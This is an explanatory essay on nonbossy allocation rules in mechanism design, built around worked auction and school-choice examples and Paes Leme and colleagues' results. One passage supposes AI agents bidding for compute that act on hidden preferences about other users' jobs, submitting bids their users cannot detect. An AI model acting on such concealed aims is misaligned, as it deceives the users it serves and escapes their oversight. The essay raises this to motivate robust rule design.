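# Nonbossy rules for allocating resources among AI agents with hidden secondary preferences

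## Truthful allocation rules and agents with a second aim

An allocation rule, or mechanism, is a procedure that turns agents' reports about what they want into a decision on who gets what and who pays what. Examples include auctions and the systems that match pupils to schools or share out time on a computing cluster. Only the agent knows what a thing is worth to it, so whoever runs the rule has to rely on the agent's report, and the agent can misreport if it would benefit from doing so. Much of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies these rules, is a search for rules under which agents never benefit from misreporting.

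Under some truthful rules, an agent can misreport without gaining or losing anything itself, yet make a large difference to another agent. Whether it does so depends on how it feels about the others, which the rule's designer usually can't know. A nonbossy rule prevents this, because no agent can change what others get or pay without changing what it gets or pays itself.

### Reports, payments and honesty

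In the standard model, an agent assigns a value v(o) to each result o that it might receive. Its report is the valuation it submits, whether true or false. The rule maps all the reports to an allocation f and a list of payments p. An agent's primary utility is the value of its own result minus what it pays, v(o) − p. An agent that values a slot on a cluster at 10 and gets it for 7 has a primary utility of 3, and an agent that gets nothing and pays nothing has a primary utility of 0.

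A rule is truthful if honest reporting maximises an agent's primary utility whatever the others report, including when the others lie and when the agent knows exactly what they will report. Most of the literature calls such rules strategy-proof or incentive compatible. *Nonbossy Mechanisms* (Paes Leme, Schneider and Zhang, 2023) uses "primarily incentive compatible" because it also studies agents with further aims. A rule is individually rational if an agent that reports its true values never ends up worse off than if it had stayed out, that is, if its v(o) − p is never negative.

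The simplest truthful rule is a posted price, where the seller sets a price in advance and the agent accepts or declines. The agent has no reason to misreport its value because its report can't change the price. With several agents and one item, the seller can use sequential posted prices, offering the item to one agent after another, each at a price fixed beforehand, until one accepts. The seller can also collect all the agents' valuations at the start and give the item to the first agent, in the same order, whose reported value exceeds its price.

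In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, trace the idea to William Vickrey, who showed in 1961 that this rule makes honest reporting a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. This is because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins, but not the price it pays if it does. Suppose the item is worth 7 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is 4, every bid above 4 wins at a price of 4, so lowering the bid to 5 gains nothing. If the best rival bid is 10, the bidder can win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7. Bidding 7 is best in both cases, so the bidder doesn't need to know what its rivals bid.

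VCG payments, named after Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, extend the same idea to more complicated allocations. The rule picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each agent pays the loss its report imposes on the others, which is the total value they could have had without it minus the total value they get with it. For a single item, the winner pays the second-highest bid. Suppose there are two identical slots and three agents, each wanting one, with values of 10, 7 and 5. Without the first agent, the other two would get both slots, worth 12 to them in total. With it, they get 7, so the first agent pays 5. The second agent also pays 5 (15 minus 10), and the third gets nothing and pays nothing.

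### Two bidders and one slot

Agents A and B bid for one compute slot in a second-price auction. The slot is worth 10 to A and 7 to B. If both bid honestly, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3. We now keep A's bid at 10 and vary B's.

| B's bid | Who gets the slot | A pays | A's primary utility | B pays | B's primary utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (honest) | A | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
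| 9.99 | A | 9.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | B | 0 | 0 | 10 | −3 |

Truthfulness guards against the kind of misreport in the last row, where B overbids, wins and is worse off for it. In the first three rows, A gets the slot and B gets nothing and pays nothing. B's primary utility is therefore zero in all three, and truthfulness does not settle which of the three bids it will make. But B's choice determines how A and the seller split the money: A's gain rises from almost nothing to the full value of the slot, while the seller's revenue falls from 9.99 to zero.

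A has no such freedom, because any bid above 7 gives the same result for everyone and any bid below 7 loses A the slot. Only a losing bidder has this freedom. It exists because, to keep bidders truthful, the winner's price must be set by someone else's bid.

Adding bidders somewhat narrows the range over which a losing bidder can move the winner's price. Thomson (2014), in *Non-bossiness*, a survey of the property, points out that the second-highest bidder can move this price anywhere between the third-highest valuation and the highest without changing its own position. If a third agent bids 5, B can lower A's price only to 5. B can raise the price as easily as before, and the third agent can raise it too. With two slots and VCG payments, the losing agent's report sets the price for both winners, so reporting 6.99 instead of 5 makes each of them pay 6.99.

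B needs some idea of what A will bid. If A had bid 4, B would have lost the slot by bidding 0, when it could have bought it at a profit of 3. Bidding 9.99 is a mistake against a rival who bids 8, because B would win and pay 8 for something worth 7. A cautious agent that knows nothing about its rivals might well bid honestly. But a truthful rule is supposed to work whatever the agents know about each other, and once B knows that A will outbid it, the guarantee gives B no reason to choose its honest bid over any other losing bid. If B wants A to do well, honest bidding by both is not an equilibrium, because B strictly prefers bidding 0.

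### Secondary preferences

Textbook economics avoids the problem by assuming that agents are selfish. Mizukami and Wakayama (2005), in *Relationships between Non-Bossiness and Nash Implementability*, observe that under this assumption an agent in B's position has no reason to use its influence over the others, and they call this a key to making VCG-type rules work well. Much depends on this assumption, but even a purely selfish B is indifferent between 0, 7 and 9.99, which gives little reason to expect 7.

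Paes Leme and his co-authors drop the assumption and change as little else as they can. Their agents have secondary preferences about other agents' results, which matter only when choosing between reports that give the agent itself the same allocation and payment. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. So B will bid 0 to save A 7, but it would not give up a cent of its own to save A a million.

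An agent that values a slot at 7 and can buy it for exactly 7 has a primary utility of zero whether or not it buys, even though buying and not buying are different results. Paes Leme and colleagues break such ties by giving every agent a fixed order over its own possible results, so that concern for others matters only between outcomes that give the agent the same result.

They put no limit on what a secondary preference may be, so it can be kind, spiteful or something stranger. In one of their examples, two bidders dislike forcing each other to make awkward payments, so a bidder that expects to lose rounds its bid to a whole cent. In another, an agent wants its main competitor to pay as much as possible and, where that payment is the same, wants a lesser competitor to pay as much as possible. No utility function can represent the preference in this last example, which is one reason for defining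 secondary preferences as orderings rather than as small amounts added to v(o) − p.

Paes Leme and colleagues think it makes little sense for the designer to ask agents how they would like the others to fare and have the rule take the answers into account. Some agents have no secondary aims and would find the question baffling. The possible answers range over every combination of what everyone else gets and pays, so collecting them would take a great deal of effort for a small benefit. Designers of matching systems already ask for less than full preferences, often only a ranking. A more basic obstacle is that agents may not know beforehand whether they have secondary aims. And an agent that wants a rival to overpay has good reason not to say so.

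The leading example is a broker who represents two clients in the same auction and is obliged by law or contract to get the best available result for each. If the clients have the values of A and B above, the broker can bid 7 or 0 for B. B gets nothing either way, and could not have outbid any rival at a profit. The broker bids 0, which saves A 7 at the seller's expense and leaves the auction with no revenue, yet the broker has met its duty to both clients. Real-estate brokers, literary agents and art dealers are in roughly this position.

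### What makes a rule nonbossy

Write vᵢ for the report of agent i, v₋ᵢ for the reports of all the others, and v′ᵢ for some other report that agent i could make. The parts of the allocation and payments that belong to agent i are fᵢ and pᵢ. A rule is nonbossy if, for every agent and every set of reports:

if fᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) = fᵢ(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ) and pᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) = pᵢ(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ),

then f(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) = f(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ) and p(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) = p(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ).

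In words, if an agent changes its report and its own allocation and payment stay the same, everyone else's stay the same too. Suppose agent B changes its report from 7 to 0. B gets no slot and pays 0 both times, so the first line holds. The second line fails because A's payment drops from 7 to 0. One such case is enough to make the second-price auction bossy.

Sequential posted prices are nonbossy. Suppose the seller offers the slot to A at 6 and, if A refuses, to B at 6. A buys, and B's report cannot change A's price. A could let B have the slot by reporting a value below 6, but it would give up a purchase on which it gains 4.

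The auction example violates the definition only through payments, since A got the slot under all three of B's losing bids. Some economists use a version that ignores payments, and Thomson notes that the second-price auction satisfies it. That version would not stop B from changing what A pays. A third version, welfare nonbossiness, considers utilities instead of allocations and payments. It requires that no agent can change another's utility while keeping its own the same. The second-price auction fails this too, since B can move A's utility from 3 to 10 while its own stays at zero. Posted prices can also fail it when an agent's value exactly equals its price. The agent then gets the same utility from buying or refusing, but its choice decides whether the next agent in line receives an offer.

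The term "nonbossy" goes back to Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's *Strategy-proof Allocation Mechanisms at Differentiable Points* (1981), which studies rules without payments. Their example of a bossy rule has three agents and a stock of goods. If the first agent's preferences fall in one category, the second agent receives everything; otherwise the third does. The first agent never gets anything, so it has no reason to lie and the rule is truthful. The rule is bossy because the first agent's report changes what the others get without changing what it gets itself. As Thomson complains, the name has misled people, because a dictatorial rule, one that always gives a chosen agent its favourite result, is typically nonbossy. A dictator can have a lot of influence over what others get, but nonbossiness only rules out influence that leaves the agent's own result unchanged.

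Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein wanted simple rules and were not thinking of brokers or spite. In many economic models, the final allocation can be worked out from how each agent would trade one good for another at the margin, and they argued that bossy rules could not be this simple. Thomson shows that this argument fails even in the most familiar case, a market with a clearing price, the single price at which total demand equals supply. In his example, three traders each start with 5 units of a good that can serve as money and 5 units of another good. At a price of 1, the second trader sells two units of the other good to the third for 2, and the first keeps what it has. If the first trader's marginal valuation of that good rises from 1 to 2, the clearing price doubles and the third trader pays 4 for the same two units, while the first still holds its original 5 and 5.

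Thomson is skeptical of nonbossiness overall. In the models where economists had imposed it, agents are assumed to care only about their own results, so he sees little for the property to prevent except side deals, which call for stronger conditions anyway. He thinks it is mainly useful for making proofs manageable. This is a fair criticism of the older literature, but it applies much less when agents have preferences about each other. Thomson himself names lexicographic preferences of this kind as perhaps the smallest step away from pure self-interest.

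An AI agent that requests compute, or a place in a queue, on behalf of a user is much like the broker. The user has given it a primary aim and can check whether the job ran and what it cost. But losing bids of 0, 7 and 9.99 all return the same empty result, so a preference about other users' jobs could influence which one the agent submits without the user noticing. A trained model has no list of its preferences that the user, the developer or the seller of the compute could consult. The agents of many different users may also be copies of one model, which would make them equivalent to a single broker with a very large number of clients. A seller in that market needs a rule that is robust to any secondary aims, and Paes Leme and colleagues proved that the rules with this property are exactly those that are both truthful and nonbossy.

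## Why hidden secondary preferences call for nonbossy rules

The theorem linking secondary preferences to nonbossiness has a short proof, but its assumptions need more attention because they determine which agents it applies to and how much protection it offers.

### Two rankings

Paes Leme and colleagues formalise secondary preferences by giving each agent two rankings. The internal ranking covers what the agent itself gets and pays. It orders these combinations by primary utility and breaks ties by the agent's fixed order over the things it might get. The external ranking covers what the other agents get and pay, and applies only when the agent itself gets and pays the same in both results being compared.

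The proof twice uses the fact that two different pairs of allocation and payment can never tie in an agent's internal ranking. If the agent gets the same allocation in both pairs, it prefers the lower payment. If it gets different allocations with the same primary utility, its fixed order decides.

A rule is robust if an agent never prefers the complete result of a misreport to that of an honest report, whatever the other agents report and whatever the agent's external ranking. Paes Leme and his co-authors prove in Theorem 1 that a rule is robust if and only if it is truthful and nonbossy.

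### The proof

Suppose a rule is truthful and nonbossy, and an agent is considering a misreport. Because the rule is truthful, the agent can't rank its own allocation and payment under the misreport above the pair it would get by reporting honestly. If it ranks the misreport's pair lower, it rejects the misreport, regardless of how it feels about the others' outcomes. If it ranks the two pairs the same, they are identical. Nonbossiness then guarantees that everyone else's allocation and payment are the same too, so the agent's external ranking gives it no reason to misreport.

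For the other direction, suppose a rule is robust. It must be truthful, because an agent that could get a better pair by lying would lie however it felt about the others. Now suppose the rule is also bossy. Then, with everyone else's reports held fixed, some agent i has two reports, r and s, that give i the same pair but give another agent j different pairs. Agent j can't be indifferent between its two pairs, so let s be the report that gives j the pair it prefers. Suppose r is i's true valuation and i wants j to do as well as possible. Reporting s helps j and leaves i's own pair unchanged, so i lies. This contradicts robustness, so the rule can't be bossy.

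In the second-price auction for the compute slot, i is the losing bidder B, j is the winner A, r is a bid of 7 and s is a bid of 0. If B wants A to do badly, the same argument works with r and s swapped. B then values the slot at 0 but bids 7 to make A pay.

The second half of the proof needs only one agent with one kind of secondary preference, at one set of reports. A bossy rule therefore fails in some possible case, which may be rare. The theorem doesn't measure how often or how badly a bossy rule would fail in practice.

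### Which secondary preferences must be possible

The first half of the proof works for any external ranking, including that of an agent who wants its main competitor, and then its lesser one, to pay as much as possible. No utility function can represent this ranking. For each amount x that the main competitor pays, the function would have to be higher when the lesser competitor pays 1 than when it pays 0, and these two values mark out an interval on the number line. The intervals for different values of x can't overlap, because any increase in x outweighs whatever the lesser competitor pays. Each interval contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as possible values of x. This is impossible if payments can be any real number, because the real numbers, unlike fractions, can't be numbered one by one. A utility function does exist if payments come in whole cents,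 so the example has little practical importance, but it shows that the theorem covers more than agents who add a small multiple of somebody else's utility to their own.

The second half requires far less variety in secondary preferences. In an appendix, Paes Leme and colleagues replace "any ordering" with a richness assumption, which requires only that for every pair of agents i and j, i might have a secondary preference that gives top priority either to j's interests or to harming j. A designer who is sure that agents are never spiteful therefore still needs a nonbossy rule if they might be kind. If the designer could be sure that agents were indifferent to each other, truthfulness alone would be enough, as in the textbook case.

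The proof deals with one pair of agents at a time, so a rule can safely let i affect j if i cannot care what happens to j. School admissions are an example. In deferred acceptance, a standard way of assigning students to schools, each student applies to her favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This continues until every student has a provisional place or has run out of acceptable schools.

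Deferred acceptance is truthful but bossy. Suppose that schools X, Y and Z have one seat each. Ana wants X and then Y, Ben wants Y and then X, and Cleo wants X and then Z. School X ranks Ben first, Cleo second and Ana third, and school Y ranks Ana above Ben. When all three apply honestly, Cleo displaces Ana at X. Ana then applies to Y and displaces Ben, who applies to X and displaces Cleo. Cleo goes to Z, while Ana and Ben get their second choices. If Cleo had put Z first, she would still have gone to Z, but Ana and Ben would have got their first choices.

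Duque-Rosas, Pereyra and Torres-Martínez (2024), in *Local Non-bossiness*, prove that under deferred acceptance, a student can't change who else attends her school without changing her own school. So if students care first about which school they attend and then only about who else attends it, deferred acceptance remains truthful. It is also the only truthful rule that is stable, meaning that no student gets a school she finds unacceptable, or prefers a school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. But if even one student's secondary preferences extend beyond her own school, there may be no rule that is both stable and truthful. Cleo would have such preferences if she wanted her friend Ana to get into X.

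A designer who wants to keep a bossy rule therefore has to know the limits of the agents' concern for each other. In school choice, the designer has some evidence, because many empirical studies have found that families care about schoolmates. In an auction there are usually no such limits, because a broker's other client could be any other bidder and the seller cannot tell which.

### Ties and lotteries

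Even with posted prices, a problem arises when an agent's value exactly equals the price. Giving each agent a strict order over its own results removes this problem, but agents then have to report more than their values. If an agent reports a value of 6 and the price is 6, the seller can't tell from the value alone whether the agent wants the slot, so the report must also include the agent's tie-breaking order. In practice, the seller can instead quote the price and let the agent accept or decline.

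Paes Leme and colleagues also show that, without strict tie-breaking and with nonbossiness stated in utilities, their description of the qualifying auctions still holds except where an agent's value is zero or exactly equals one of the prices. These exceptions are vanishingly unlikely if values can be any real number. They are more of a concern when bidders and sellers both favor round numbers, though a seller who knows that bidders think in whole cents can avoid matching their values by setting a price such as 6.003.

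The assumption that an agent always puts its own result first, however small the stakes, is harder to accept. With lotteries, a designer can make a rule nonbossy while changing it very little. Paes Leme and colleagues observe that the designer can take any truthful rule for selling identical items and, with a tiny probability, run a different truthful rule in which an agent's chance of winning always rises with its report. An agent that changes its report then always changes its own chance of winning, so it cannot affect the others without affecting itself.

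This can amount to very little. Suppose the seller runs a second-price auction 999 times in 1,000. Otherwise, it picks A or B at random and offers that agent the slot at a random price between 0 and 20. If B bids 0 instead of 7, it gives up any chance of a bargain in the random offer. Its expected loss is about 0.0006, while A's expected saving is almost 7. The combined rule is nonbossy (for values up to 20), and an agent that never sacrifices anything for others will bid honestly, but one willing to give up a thousandth of a unit to help A won't. After making this observation, Paes Leme and his co-authors restrict the rest of their results to rules that do not randomise.

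### Obvious strategy-proofness

Nonbossiness is distinct from obvious strategy-proofness, a well-known condition in auction design that is stronger than truthfulness, though the two may seem similar. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2015) starts from a puzzle about ascending (English) auctions, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. Choosing when to drop out is strategically the same as choosing a bid in a sealed-bid second-price auction, yet people in laboratory experiments find the best strategy much more often in the ascending auction.

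Li's explanation is that honesty is easier to recognise as the best strategy under some truthful rules than under others. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where an agent could first depart from its honest strategy, the worst possible outcome of staying honest is at least as good as the best possible outcome of departing. Consider a bidder who values an item at 10. In a sealed-bid auction, a bid of 11 might win at a low price and a bid of 10 might lose, so the best case for lying is better than the worst case for honesty. To see that lying doesn't help, the bidder has to go through the possible rival bids one at a time. In an ascending auction that has reached 8, dropping out gives the bidder nothing, and staying in until 10 can't cause a loss. Once the price has passed 10, staying in can't bring a profit. In the laboratory, Li compared three obviously strategy-proof rules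 with three merely truthful ones that should have produced the same results. In all three comparisons, subjects chose the best strategy more often under the obviously strategy-proof rule, even after five rounds with feedback.

The ascending auction is nevertheless bossy. If A values the slot at 10 and B values it at 7, an honest B drops out at 7. But if B knows A's value, it can drop out at once and let A have the slot for nothing, or stay in until 9.99, making A pay that price. Li's condition compares only B's own results, which are the same in each case. Li also proves that, under an obviously strategy-proof rule, no group can misreport so that every member is strictly better off. This doesn't prevent B from helping A, because B's primary utility stays at zero.

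For the reverse case, Paes Leme and colleagues construct a small abstract rule, illustrated here with an added story and numbers. Two agents share a machine that can run on a day schedule, a night schedule or a mixed one. Each agent is a day type or a night type. A day type values the day schedule at 1, the mixed one at 1.1 and the night one at 0.2. A night type values them, in the same order, at 0, 1.1 and 1.2. If both agents report the same type, they get the matching schedule free. If their reports differ, they get the mixed schedule and the agent that reported night pays 1.

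| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Schedule | Payment | Agent 1's primary utility | Agent 2's primary utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| day | day | day | none | 1 | 1 |
| night | night | night | none | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| night | day | mixed | agent 1 pays 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| day | night | mixed | agent 2 pays 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The rule is truthful. If the other agent reports day, a night type gets 0.1 by being honest and 0 by lying. If the other agent reports night, a night type gets 1.2 by being honest and 1.1 by lying. A day type gets 1 by being honest and 0.1 by lying in the first case, and 1.1 by being honest and 0.2 by lying in the second. The rule is also nonbossy, because the agents share one schedule and any change in either agent's report changes that schedule.

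But honesty is not obviously the best strategy. One agent has to report first, and if it is a night type, honesty might leave it with only 0.1, while a lie might get it 1.1. This is true whichever agent goes first, so changing the order wouldn't help.

Obvious strategy-proofness helps agents that can't work out that honesty is best for them, while nonbossiness matters when agents understand a rule well enough to find misreports that leave them no worse off. Sequential posted prices for a single item have both properties.

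### Thomson's doubts

Thomson reviewed the reasons economists had given for nonbossiness and was sceptical because he thought those reasons generally supported a stronger or different condition.

One of these reasons was collusion. If B can lower A's price without losing anything itself, A might offer B a share of the savings. Under a truthful rule the scheme is fairly safe for both, since A can keep bidding honestly and B gets the same result as before. But Thomson questions why agents who can make such deals would stop there. Both might misreport, or one might accept a worse result in return for compensation. A designer worried about collusion needs a rule that also withstands these schemes, and nonbossiness is too weak to ensure that.

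The arguments from fairness have a similar weakness. One principle of solidarity is that when an agent's preferences change, the others should all gain or all lose, since none of them is responsible for the change. Suppose the rule is efficient and the agent whose preferences changed still gets the same share of a fixed stock. The others then have the same goods to divide as before, so they can't all gain or all lose. Solidarity therefore requires that none of them be affected, which is close to nonbossiness. But Thomson sees no reason for someone who values solidarity to apply it only when a single agent's preferences change and its own share stays the same. Nonbossiness also allows very unequal divisions.

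Theorem 1 gives a reason that fits nonbossiness much better. If agents have secondary preferences of the kind that Paes Leme and his co-authors describe, nonbossiness is exactly what a truthful rule needs. An agent with such a preference can act on it without a partner or compensation, so the designer has no transfer to detect or forbid. The agent also never accepts a loss for itself, which rules out one of the further schemes that Thomson had in mind. Joint misreports by several agents are a separate problem.

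Thomson adds that if agents care about each other's welfare, the natural condition is that no agent can change another's welfare while its own allocation stays the same. With strict internal rankings, this condition is equivalent to nonbossiness, since any change in what an agent gets or pays moves it up or down its own ranking. Economists who study nonbossiness now also work with lexicographic preferences, as Duque-Rosas and colleagues do for the students in their model.

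Nonbossiness is also desirable when agents are purely selfish. A truthful rule makes honesty a best strategy, but the agents may settle into another equilibrium. Suppose A bids 0 and B bids 12 in the second-price auction. B gets the slot and pays nothing. A could win only by bidding more than 12, and would then pay 12 for something worth 10 to it. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the slot goes to the agent that values it less.

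In *Secure implementation*, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) look for rules under which honesty is a dominant strategy and every Nash equilibrium gives the result that honesty would. They prove that all such rules are nonbossy, in the slightly stronger sense that no agent can change the result without changing its own utility. Suppose an agent could do this by misreporting while everyone else was honest. The misreport would be as good for it as the truth, and the others would have no reason to change their reports, since honesty is a dominant strategy. The misreport would therefore be part of an equilibrium with the wrong result.

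Nonbossiness alone is not sufficient for this. Suppose three people choose a number by taking the median of their reports. All three want 8, but all three report 3. None can move the median alone, so the result stays at 3, even though the rule is truthful and nonbossy. To exclude such cases, Saijo and colleagues need the further condition that if no agent's switch to another report would change the result by itself, all of them switching together must not change it either.

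Thomson's objection to nonbossiness remains unanswered. Rules allocate goods according to their scarcity, and one agent's preferences can affect how scarce a good is for everyone else without giving any reason to change that agent's own share. In the second-price auction, B's losing bid is useful because it shows what the slot would have been worth to somebody else, but a nonbossy rule can't use that bid to set A's price. Requiring nonbossiness rules out both the second-price auction and deferred acceptance.

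The loss depends on the setting. Saijo and colleagues show that when agents jointly decide how much of a shared good to produce, VCG-type payments can be nonbossy, because any change in an agent's report changes the amount produced and therefore the agent's own result. The second-price auction lacks this safeguard, because a losing bidder can vary its bid widely and still get nothing. For indivisible items, whether protection against secondary preferences is worth having depends a good deal on which auctions remain once bossy ones are ruled out.

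## The auctions that are both truthful and nonbossy

Paes Leme and colleagues then worked out which rules are both truthful and nonbossy, starting with payments. Their results cover only rules that don't randomise.

### Payments depend only on who gets what

In the second-price auction, a losing bid can change what the winner pays without changing who wins. Paes Leme and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that this can't happen under a truthful and nonbossy rule, provided that agents' possible valuations are varied enough. If two sets of reports lead to the same complete allocation, each agent must pay the same amount in both cases. The seller can therefore set the payments for each possible allocation before seeing any reports, and the reports only determine which allocation is chosen.

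The condition on valuations is called the upper semilattice property. For any result an agent might get and any two valuations it might have, there must be a possible valuation under which that result's lead over every alternative is at least as large as under either of the two. For example, if there is a single slot and the two valuations are 7 and 10, a valuation of 10 works if the result is getting the slot, and a valuation of 0 works if the result is getting nothing. The condition also holds for agents who want only one particular bundle of items, and for agents who want a facility as close to them as possible. In the facility case, the required valuation is that of an agent located exactly at the facility.

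The shared machine from the previous section does not meet the condition. Its rule is truthful and nonbossy, yet the mixed schedule can occur with two different sets of payments, because whichever agent reported night pays 1. This is possible because every agent is either a day type or a night type. A night type prefers the mixed schedule to the day schedule by 1.1, and a day type prefers it to the night schedule by 0.9, but neither type prefers it to both by these margins.

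Suppose there is also a third type, which values the mixed schedule at 2 and the other two at 0. When agent 1 reports night and agent 2 reports day, agent 1 pays 1 and agent 2 pays nothing. If agent 1 then changes its report to the new type, a truthful rule must still give it the mixed schedule, which was already its best available result and now beats the others by more. Agent 1 must also still pay 1, because if two reports led to the same schedule at different prices, an agent would always make the cheaper report. Since agent 1's own result is unchanged, nonbossiness implies that agent 2 still pays nothing. For the same reasons, changing agent 2's report to the new type has no effect either, so when both agents report the new type, agent 1 pays 1 and agent 2 pays nothing.

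But agent 1 could equally have started by reporting day and agent 2 by reporting night. The same two changes then lead to the same final reports, but with agent 2 paying 1 and agent 1 paying nothing. The same reports can't produce two different sets of payments, so the rule can't be extended to the new type without becoming untruthful or bossy. The general proof, for any number of agents, likewise takes two sets of reports that give the same allocation and changes them one agent at a time until they are identical. No payment changes along the way, so the payments must have been the same at the start.

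The theorem allows an agent's price to depend on what the others get. For example, a seller with two slots could offer one to A at 6, then offer the other to B at 5 if A bought or 3 if A refused. A can lower B's price by refusing, but only by giving up its own slot. B's price can't depend on how close A came to buying.

### One item

With one item, the allocation only specifies who wins, so each agent has a single price that it pays if it wins. Losers pay nothing, because charging them would violate individual rationality. If several agents are willing to pay their prices, the winner is always the one who comes first in some fixed order (Theorem 4). Every truthful, individually rational and nonbossy rule for one item is therefore a sequence of posted prices.

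Paes Leme and his co-authors derive this from a more general result about several units, but a more direct argument works for one item. Any agent that can ever win must win if it reports more than its price and everyone else reports zero. Suppose we start from reports at which it wins and lower the others' reports to zero. The others were already losing, and nonbossiness prevents them from changing the winner.

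Suppose that A and B both report more than their prices and everyone else reports zero. One of them must win, because otherwise B could give A the item by reporting zero, without changing its own outcome, and the rule would be bossy. Say that A wins. If B could win instead by reporting a higher value, it would pay its fixed price, which is less than the item is worth to it, so the rule would not be truthful. A also can't lose by reporting less, as long as its report stays above its price. So if A beats B for one such pair of reports, it beats B for every such pair.

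These pairwise contests can't form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three are willing to pay their prices. If A wins, B can report zero, which leaves A against C, and C gets the item. B gets nothing either way, so the rule is bossy. The same argument applies if B or C wins. If nobody wins, C can report zero, and A gets the item. Since there are no cycles, the agents can be ranked in a single order, and the seller can approach them in that order.

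Suppose the slot is worth 7 to B, 10 to A and 5 to C, and the seller plans to offer it to B at 8, then to A at 6 and then to C at 3. B refuses, A buys and gains 4, and C never receives an offer.

| Misreport | Effect on the other agents | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| B reports 0 instead of 7 | none | 0 |
| B reports 9 | A loses the slot and its gain of 4 | 1 |
| A reports 5 | C buys the slot for 3 and gains 2 | 4 |
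| C reports 0, or 100 | none | 0 |

A receives an offer only if B refuses, so the seller can set A's price in advance and B's refusal can't affect it. If the seller instead collects full valuations at the start, it learns whether B values the slot at 7 or at 2, and it might want to charge A more if B's value is 7. But B could then raise or lower A's price by changing its report, without changing its own outcome. The same problem arises if the seller uses B's report to decide whether A or C gets the next offer.

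The seller can still base the prices and the order on anything it knew beforehand, such as the results of earlier sales. But the theorem covers only a single sale. Agents who expect that refusing now will lower prices in later sales have another reason to refuse, which nonbossiness does not remove.

*Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) arrives at the same ordered take-it-or-leave-it offers for bidders whose only secondary aim is to reduce other bidders' gains.

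First-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, are nonbossy because a losing bidder can't change the winner's price without winning itself. But they aren't truthful, since every bidder has reason to bid less than its value, and how much less depends on what it expects the others to bid. In *Non-bossiness and First-Price Auctions*, Pycia and Raghavan (2022) assume that bidders reach an equilibrium instead of requiring truthfulness. They find that the first-price auction with no minimum price is essentially the only nonbossy, individually rational rule that is efficient in equilibrium, so a seller who also wants truthfulness has to give up efficiency.

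### Several identical units

When there are several identical units and each agent wants at most one, an allocation is the set of agents who get a unit. By the payment theorem, each set has its own prices. This allows rules that sequential posted prices can't reproduce. For example, a seller with two slots can offer A and B one each at a price of 4, on condition that both accept. B can deprive A of a slot only by giving up its own, and if B values a slot at 3, it can help A only by buying its own slot for 4.

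Paes Leme and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that every truthful, individually rational and nonbossy rule in this setting is a decision list with exceptions. Each line names a set of agents and a price for each. A line is acceptable if every agent it names reports a value at least as high as that agent's price. A line can also have exceptions, which are other lines. The seller goes down the list and applies the first acceptable line that has no acceptable exceptions.

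The example has three agents, called A, B and C here, and enough units for all of them at a price of 1 each. If all three are willing to pay, each gets a unit. Otherwise at most one does, with A taking priority over B, B over C, and C over A.

| Line | Who gets a unit | Price | Skip this line if this one is also acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | 1 each | – |
| 2 | A | 1 | line 3 |
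| 3 | C | 1 | line 4 |
| 4 | B | 1 | line 2 |
| 5 | nobody | – | – |

Suppose that a unit is worth 3 to A, 2 to B and 0.5 to C. Line 1 fails because C won't pay 1. Line 2 is acceptable and line 3 isn't, so A gets a unit for 1. B gets nothing, even though it would pay 1 and units are left over.

C can help B by reporting a value of 1 or more. Line 1 then applies and B gains 1, but C has to pay 1 for a unit worth only 0.5 to it, so an agent that always puts its own result first won't do this. B can't help itself, because no report from B alone would make line 1 acceptable, and line 4 is blocked as long as A is willing to pay. If B reports 0 out of spite, A still gets its unit at the same price.

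With one item, a circle of precedence was impossible because, when all three agents were willing to pay, some losing agent could change the winner by dropping out. Here all three get units in that case, so an agent that drops out loses the units it would have received. The exceptions in lines 2, 3 and 4 are necessary because without them, the agent whose line came first would take precedence over both of the others.

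The exceptions in the table work only if the seller reads the lines in the right order. If line 5 came first, it would always apply, because it includes no agent who could refuse. To make the order irrelevant, the seller can add line 1 to the exceptions of all the other lines, and lines 2, 3 and 4 to those of line 5. Exactly one line then qualifies, whatever the agents report. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that every truthful, individually rational and nonbossy rule in this setting can be written in this order-free form.

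Lists in this form are always individually rational and nonbossy, but some are not truthful. Suppose that A can have a slot on its own for 3, or A and B can have one each for 5, and that the joint offer takes precedence whenever both would accept it. If a slot is worth 6 to A and 7 to B, A pays 5 when it reports honestly, but it can get a slot for 3 by reporting 4. The rule is still nonbossy, because A can't take B's slot away without changing its own payment. Paes Leme and colleagues give an exact test that excludes such lists. In essence, once the other agents' reports are fixed, an agent must not be able to get a unit at two different prices.

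The proof that lists are sufficient also replaces reports one at a time. Suppose a rule picks line S for one set of reports and line T for another, although both lines are acceptable in both cases. Starting from each set, the proof lowers each agent's report in turn to the smaller of that agent's two values. An agent with a unit can still pay its price, and an agent without one still gets nothing, so by nonbossiness nothing changes for anyone. Both sets end as the same reports, for which the rule would have to pick both S and T. This is impossible, so the choice can depend only on which lines are acceptable, not on how far anyone's value exceeds a price.

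A seller therefore has only a finite number of prices and exceptions to choose, and Paes Leme and colleagues point out that it could in principle find the best rule by brute force. With three agents, there are at most eight lines and twelve prices, but with twenty there are more than a million possible lines, so in practice a seller would have to use only simple lists.

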